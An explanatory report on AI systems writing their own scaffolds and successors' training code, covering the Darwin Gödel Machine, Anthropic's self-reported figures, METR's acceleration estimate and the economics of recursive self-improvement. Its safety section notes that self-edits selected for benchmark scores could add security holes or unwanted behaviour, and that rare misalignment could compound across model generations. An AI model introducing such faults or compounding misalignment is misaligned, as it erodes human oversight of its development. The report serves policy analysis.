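# Why AI labs struggle to hold back jointly from letting AI systems rewrite their own code

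## What it means for an AI system to change its own code

Self-modification means that an AI system changes the software around it, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or the code that trains its successor. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which each AI system helps to build a more capable one. For decades both were mostly topics for theorists, but they are now a practical matter at the frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Engineers at these labs hand much of their programming to their models, and part of that programming goes into the next model. The use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems is called AI R&D automation.

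In this report, a model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and code. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To carry out tasks, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A model and its scaffold together make an agent, which can open files, run programs and work for hours. Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

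### What a system might change

The scaffold is the easiest thing to change. Its files are readable, an edit takes effect the next time the agent runs, and a programmer can compare the old and new versions line by line.

Weights are harder to change and check than code. A system could retrain itself, or write the program that does so, but training a large model takes a great deal of compute. Training also produces a new set of numbers that nobody can read like an edited file, so people have to learn what changed mostly by testing.

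An AI system can also write the code that trains its successor, such as the programs that prepare data, run experiments and keep thousands of chips busy. This code affects only the next model and leaves the system that wrote it unchanged. "Self-modification" is therefore a slightly loose name, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" refers to.

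The choice of what to research comes last. It covers which problems deserve the compute, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. These decisions determine what code anyone writes, although they are not code themselves.

Most self-modification at the labs today is work on training code and the software that supports it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, writes most of the code. Engineers direct and review the work, but they no longer need to supply the method, only the goal. Another copy of Claude also checks each proposed change for bugs before it enters the codebase.

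People are still much better than AI systems at choosing goals, though Anthropic found some improvement in its models. Its staff collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Because the first set was picked for the researchers' mistakes, the test is poor evidence that Claude has better judgement than they do, but it is decent evidence that newer models choose better than older ones.

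### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

In 1965, before any AI system could improve on its own design, the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". His argument assumes a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so it is little help in understanding labs' current situation, where AI does some of the design work well and some of it badly.

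Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, set an earlier starting point. His "seed AI" only has to be good enough at changing its own architecture that each round of changes makes the next easier, even if it doesn't surpass people at everything.

Neither man gave a procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, did so in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine starts with some ordinary method for solving problems, a set of axioms describing its own hardware, its starting code, its environment and its rewards, and a second program that searches for proofs. Write U for the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new program for which it can prove

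U(switch to the new program now) > U(keep the old program and go on searching).

When the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new program. The right-hand side makes this test demanding because continuing to search preserves the chance of finding something better later. A new program may therefore fail the test even if it is better than the old one. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that this includes the proof searcher.

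No one has built a full Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The weakness of this design is that it requires a proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so even with unlimited compute the machine would miss some real improvements. A bigger problem in practice is that no one knows how to derive the effect of an ordinary change from axioms. Whether an agent gains from an extra testing tool, for example, depends on how its model was trained and on the task.

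### A worked example: the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. The system changes its own code, tests the result, and records what worked. It edits only its scaffold, and the underlying model stays fixed.

The run began with one deliberately simple agent, which had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Around it sat an outer program, which the researchers wrote and which the agents could not alter. Each round went as follows:

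1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have better odds, and agents that already have many working offspring have worse ones, but no agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives that proposal back as a programming task and edits its own Python code. The edited copy is a new agent.
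4. The outer program tries the new agent on 10 test problems and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. In one of the two experiments the strongest agents went on to a total of 200.
5. A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive. The outer program discards the rest.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of problems. SWE-bench gives an agent a real software project and a real bug report, and asks for a fix that passes the project's own tests. Polyglot asks for solutions in several programming languages. On SWE-bench the success rate climbed from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set it more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%. (On the 50 Polyglot problems that the run itself used, the rise looked larger, from 14.0% to 38.0%. Picking the best of many agents on a small, noisy sample will tend to flatter the winner, so the result on the full set is the one to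 keep.)

The edits were ones a sensible programmer would make. One let the agent view a file by line and replace a single passage, when previously it had to work with the whole file. Another had it try a problem several times and use a second model to pick the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to test whether self-reference mattered or whether any automatic changes would have worked as well. In the first, the original simple agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. Its offspring improved early on, but the gains then tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. Both did worse than the full system. The archive seems to have helped: the line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench result twice dropped below its own parent's score before recovering, and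 a system that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have abandoned it.

The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the run, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. A better scaffold found with one model can therefore still be useful to a lab when the next model arrives.

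These results date from 2025 and should be read as historical. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, the best agent still fell short of the leading commercial ones, and Anthropic reports that models have since come close to the maximum score on the benchmark. The design also depends on the openly stated assumption that an agent that gets better at coding problems gets better at improving itself. This is plausible when self-improvement is a coding problem, but much less obvious for a system that would have to decide what is worth researching.

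Later systems have each changed a different part of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, so it can favor a mediocre agent with excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the same survey, rewrites its tools while working on a problem. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for basing each edit on one agent's record on one task, often a recent failure. Its own system compares evidence across tasks and lines of descent before changing anything. Hyperagents goes furthest in Schmidhuber's direction because, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can also change the procedure that produces the changes.

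AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind unveiled in May 2025, belongs with these systems although it does not edit its own code. A person supplies a starting algorithm and a way to score it, a language model writes variants, and the program keeps the best and repeats the process. Google used it to recover 0.7% of stranded computing resources through better scheduling and to speed up part of the mathematics used in training Gemini, the family of models on which AlphaEvolve itself runs. An AI system thus helped make its successor cheaper to train. Most self-modification inside labs is indirect in this way.

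### How much AI now does alone

Labs do not agree on what to call recursive self-improvement. Some use the term as soon as AI contributes anything to the next model, and others reserve it for AI that does the whole job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. It helps to separate three degrees. In the lowest, AI assists researchers, who run the project and hand over pieces of it. In the next, AI runs the research cycle under supervision: it designs the experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the outcome, while people set the aim and check the result. In the highest, AI runs the cycle alone and sets the aims too. (Finer scales exist. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) covers one with five levels.)

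John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of AI models to write code for the next.

AI systems already do some AI research under human supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims are the companies' own. Anthropic published a concrete example in April 2026, an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The experiment measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong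 model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control of the process and that much of the speed-up comes from using AI as a research assistant, though METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder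 of Anthropic, reads the report similarly. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

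No lab claims to have reached the highest degree. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor, but might be able to before long. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay and attacks it. Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

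Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, urges caution about how close AI is to building its own successors. The essay distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor alone. Smiths used iron to make better iron, but people directed the work. The essay also notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which someone has to specify. Salvaggio, who is further outside the industry, reaches a similar view. He describes an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing fruitless approaches and did not respond to feedback. Anthropic has a commercial incentive to see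 more autonomy than there is, but it also reports large gaps in AI's ability to choose goals. The sceptics and the company therefore largely agree on this point, though they disagree about how long the gap will last.

Speed is separate from autonomy, since a lab can move twice as fast while people still choose every aim. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones.

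### Why people want restraint

The main worry is that human understanding and testing may not keep up with the changes. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, because Claude produces changes faster than people can read them. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can turn into "rubber stamps". He would judge human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. A lab can add reviewers, slow down, or take the cheaper option of letting more changes through based on another AI system's review.

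Testing has a related weakness: selecting for a score improves whatever the score measures and may damage what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues warn that, in their own system, edits that help on a benchmark could introduce security holes or unwanted behaviour, later generations could amplify these faults, and the code could become too complex for people to follow. They found no harmful behaviour, but they ran every agent in an isolated environment under a strict time limit and had a complete archive of readable edits to review. Changes to a new model's weights leave no such record. Anthropic fears that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their makers intended, could compound as models build their successors.

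Using AI to improve AI could also make it safer. Hyperdimensional observes that every frontier lab already relies on AI to monitor agents, improve security and do safety research, so a ban on the practice would take away some of the best tools for controlling AI. That is a good argument against a blanket ban, but not for letting AI systems run their own development, which the same essay calls a bad idea and favors preventing by law. OpenAI also hopes that an automated researcher will work on safety, but concedes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

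A fair number of people, including some who build these systems, want the labs to go more slowly or to leave certain decisions to humans. A lab that did this alone would slow down while its rivals did not. This is a collective-action problem, because each lab gains by not holding back even though all of them would be better off if they all did.

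## What a lab gains by letting its AI systems write its code

The more a lab would gain by letting its AI systems write its code, the harder it is for the lab to hold back. The gains start with cheaper engineering and, if all goes well for the lab, end with more compute for its next model. Labs publish many figures on the early gains but few on the later ones.

### From cheaper code to more compute

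When AI writes and repairs the code that trains a lab's next model, each engineer gets through more work. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, so in practice nobody would have done it.

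A lab can run more experiments when code takes less time to write. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to write a program that tests it, run the program on chips and interpret the results. AI speeds up the writing, and it can also make the program run faster, so the same chips can run more tests. Experiments still have to wait for free chips, so the supply of chips limits how many a lab can run. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

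Running more experiments should give a lab better models sooner. Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A lab that repeats this cycle more often collects more small improvements before it trains its next large model. This view suits Anthropic, whose product is good at incremental work, but it is also a fair description of most engineering.

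The remaining steps are commercial. A lab with a better model can charge more for it until rivals catch up. Labs also sell other companies the coding agents that speed up their own research. Revenue and investors' money then pay for chips. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the biggest such sale ever, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A lab that completes these steps starts the next round with more compute and a better model to write its code.

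Any of these steps can fail. A rival may match the new model within weeks, or undercut its price. Limited chip production may also keep a lab from buying as many chips as it wants. Anthropic names chip production and the electricity grid among the things that could stall progress.

### The labs' own figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed numbers on AI-written code, all of them self-reported. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited them and that the company released them days after filing to go public.

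The best-known measure is AI's share of merged code, which is code accepted into the codebase that the whole company uses. As of May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the lines it merged into production. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the system that credits lines to Claude misses some and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

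The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote at least four fifths of that code, as it did across the company, then Claude's code alone is at least 6.4 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Most of it must therefore be additional to what people used to write, and its value depends on whether the extra work was worth doing. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

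The code seems to work. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree.

Anthropic also gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training can't be expected to run 52 times faster.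 The comparison between models is more reliable because they all start from the same code.

The index of research that Claude "leads", which Anthropic put at 26% in September 2026, comes closer to measuring research than a count of lines of code does. It is also self-reported, and it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A lab could hand a quarter of its research to AI and save no time if checking the work took people as long as doing it. A year earlier, Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers how much of their work they could hand over completely. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they answered at most 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

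Google uses yet another measure. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That self-reported figure is two years old and weak evidence about Google today, but it shows that Anthropic isn't the only lab that uses AI to write code.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

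Suppose that an engineer really does produce eight times as much code, all of it as good as before. In July METR (2026) worked out what this would mean for a researcher's total output, on the assumption that coding used to take half of the working time. It used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for how several inputs combine into one output. If code output grows by a factor M, and coding used to take a share β of the time, total output grows by

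M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

A more general family of formulas gave gains of 2.75 to 2.91, or 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. The true gain could be higher, because the calculation leaves out any help with the other half of the job. It could be lower, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. If half of the new lines were padding, M would be 4 and the gain would be 2.

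When AI makes a lab's researchers more productive, the lab's models improve faster, but by a smaller factor. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require compute for experiments. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

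Anthropic describes this effect as Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 52 times faster, the project finishes only 1.96 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before.

Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for more detail, including the question's wording and how long people took to answer, and suggests that Anthropic stop publishing such surveys if it doesn't find them informative. The Indian Express reports that in October, users of the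 best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the whole company's.

METR has been sceptical of such surveys for some time. In a review in May, METR (2026) noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR doubts this figure too.

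The scepticism goes back to a trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without, assigned at random. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it no longer shows how much AI helps programmers, but it is still a good reason to distrust what they say about it. Repeating the trial has become difficult. In February METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its follow-up were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore misses the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably a lower bound.

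### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A better way to tell whether a lab has sped up is to measure how fast its models improve. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

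The team held about fifteen interviews and saw a wide range of internal data. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR received test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and data on training compute, training efficiency, headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and because of its redactions, what follows covers only what outsiders can see.

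The evidence for faster progress comes mainly from one index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

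Anthropic had already published a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. These internal models also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looks only at the public models could make that argument, as thezvi concedes.

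METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than METR's confidence interval because it allows for errors that such intervals don't capture, such as an index that measures the wrong thing.

METR looked for the cause mostly by elimination. It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because the growth of Anthropic's compute has not sped up in a way that would explain it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that none of these explains why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this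 number very uncertain.

The 80% applies only to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. The extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7, well above the 1.15 to 1.2 in *My picture of the present in AI*. If engineering speed still affected overall progress as that essay describes, a pace of 1.7 would require engineering to be roughly four to six times as fast as without AI. The staff polls of fourfold and twelvefold are weak evidence, but they don't rule this out.

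METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms. It found no significant obstacle, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this finding.

### Doubts about the doubling

The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternatives ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and explain part of the apparent doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

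The shape of the curve is also debatable. When Mythos Preview was the only model clearly above the old line, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it might be a fluke and that a single point should barely change the estimate of a trend. There are more points now, but still only a few. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits quite well. If that fit is right, the lab is still accelerating, but some of last year's gain will not be repeated.

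A deeper problem is that the index covers only tasks with answers that a program or a language model can grade, and METR says the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, he reports, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's task-length chart predict. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable detail. His argument challenges the inference from benchmark scores to research ability, not METR's measurement. The experiment that Salvaggio describes supports him, since its agents handled the engineering of a research project but kept following fruitless approaches. A lab's scores could improve twice as fast while its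 ability to do original research improves less.

METR also lists reasons why its number might be too low, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The team had also thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, because new improvements get harder to find and progress depends so much on compute. Most of the people on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remains. Their change of mind is some evidence of a large acceleration, even though readers can't see what persuaded them.

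Anthropic's own estimates over the preceding months were lower. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvement. According to thezvi, the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

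These figures conflict with METR's less than they seem to. The August report compared research with AI to the same research without it, whereas METR's 1.9 compares this year to earlier years and includes whatever else has changed. METR's like-for-like figure is about 1.7, which is also below two. But the public August report omitted important information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR says that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

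The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than compute or some other input. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic still wrote in the filing for its share sale only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company in this position has reason to shade its estimates upward to impress investors, but also downward to postpone the security and monitoring measures that the policy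 requires.

### What a lab loses by abstaining

Suppose two labs start with equally good models. One uses AI throughout its research and improves at 1.9 times the old rate, while the other abstains and continues at the old rate. After a year, the first lab is ahead by 0.9 years of progress at the old rate, or almost eleven months.

On Anthropic's index, METR's trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so the old rate was about 15. The table repeats the calculation for the rates of 1.3 and 3 that would not surprise METR, assuming that both labs keep a constant pace for the year.

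| Pace of the lab that uses AI | Gap after one year, in months of progress at the old rate | Gap in index points | When the faster lab passed the abstainer's year-end level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.6 | about 5 | after 9.2 months |
| 1.9 | 10.8 | about 14 | after 6.3 months |
| 3 | 24 | about 30 | after 4 months |

If the figure is 1.3, a lab that abstains falls a few months behind, which it might survive with loyal customers or lower prices, but if it is 3, the lab ends up selling models that are two years out of date. METR's estimate is so uncertain that abstaining could mean anything from a tolerable sacrifice to commercial ruin, and a lab has to decide before it can know which.

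Even at the old rate, models improved a lot in a year. Anthropic reports that its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that a year later its best model could complete tasks that take an hour and a half. A lab that abstains in the middle row would fall behind by nearly that much in one year.

The example somewhat overstates how far the abstaining lab would fall behind, because only part of the acceleration comes from AI. If METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of it is right, a lab that gave up AI but kept Anthropic's other advantages would still move at about 1.18 times the old rate. The gap would then be 0.72 years, or between eight and nine months.

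A lab could also rule out autonomous AI research but keep the AI that assists its researchers. Most of the acceleration now comes from that assistance, so the lab would lose only a small part of the gain, much less than under a broad limit. The loss will grow if autonomous work comes to contribute more.

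## Whether a lead from self-improving systems grows or closes

A lab that stops using AI in its research for a few months falls behind its rivals, and how much this harms the lab depends on whether the gap then grows or shrinks. Suppose one of two identical labs pauses for three months and then resumes. If the other lab's better models keep speeding up its research, the gap keeps widening after the pause ends, and the lab that paused may never catch up. But the gap shrinks and the pause does little harm if the lab that paused soon picks up its rival's discoveries through papers, new hires or imitation.

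### When progress sustains itself

Better AI adds to a lab's research effort, which in turn produces better AI. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress sustains itself only if the added research effort outweighs this growing difficulty.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can estimate. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would improve at an ever faster rate even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. In simplified notation, this happens when

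r × u × c > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%:

- c is the response of capabilities to better algorithms, meaning methods that reach the same ability with less training compute.
- u is the response of research effort to capabilities.
- r is the response of algorithms to research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

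If algorithms improve by 1%, capabilities rise by c%, research effort rises by u × c%, and in time algorithms improve by a further r × u × c%. When that is more than the original 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last. Diminishing returns lower r. If algorithms improve at a speed of R^λ × A^φ, where R is research effort and A is the current level of algorithms, then r = λ/(1 − φ). When good ideas run out faster, φ is lower, which makes r smaller.

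The available estimates are rough. The compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds a year, while labs' staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled, so r is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where c is about 6.5, so each doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds around 4.5 points. For the condition to hold, u must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

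So far it seems to have done less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI sped up engineering. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they said in the company's survey, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. The product r × u × c is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough. They also think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the true product even lower.

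The later staff poll does not obviously change this. In it, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed twice the productivity gain of Mythos 5 users, but a doubling reaches 15% per point only if the two models are at most 4.5 points apart. At its recent pace, Anthropic gains 4.5 points in about eight weeks, and the two polls were months apart.

A loop below the threshold can still make a lab much faster. Suppose the lab permanently adds 1% to its research effort. Its algorithms improve by 1%, the better AI brings a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on to a total of about 2.3%. At or above the threshold, each gain is at least as large as the one before, so the total has no limit. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, and still need more people and chips to go any faster.

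The conclusion is sensitive to r. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the product 1.18, above the threshold. Combined with the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute, the threefold figure implies about 17 index points a year, close to Anthropic's pace before October 2025, while the tenfold figure implies about 25, closer to the pace since then. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. All of the authors expect u to have risen recently, because newer models help researchers more than older ones did.

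### Limits from compute and experiments

A limited supply of chips for experiments could weaken the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI agents propose ideas faster than the available chips can test them, making the agents smarter helps less and less. Nobody knows how far good judgement can replace experiments, and the one attempt to estimate this from labs' spending was inconclusive.

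Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. An extreme version is C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capabilities, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, after which capabilities stay at T² until the lab gets more chips. If real training is anything like this, a lab that pauses its AI-led research but keeps buying chips keeps part of its position. But labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their compute kept growing, and a lab with fixed compute might look for other kinds.

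AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first gains cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The researchers estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up and that its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do in general.

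Some parts of the work can also be improved only so far. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI might therefore cause rapid progress in the parts of training that are easiest to check, followed by a slowdown when the other parts become the constraint.

Revenue from better models pays for more chips, which loosens some of these limits, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already happens at individual firms. Their estimate omits this loop because it works more slowly, so it probably understates how much commercial success helps a leader stay ahead. According to METR's note, the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

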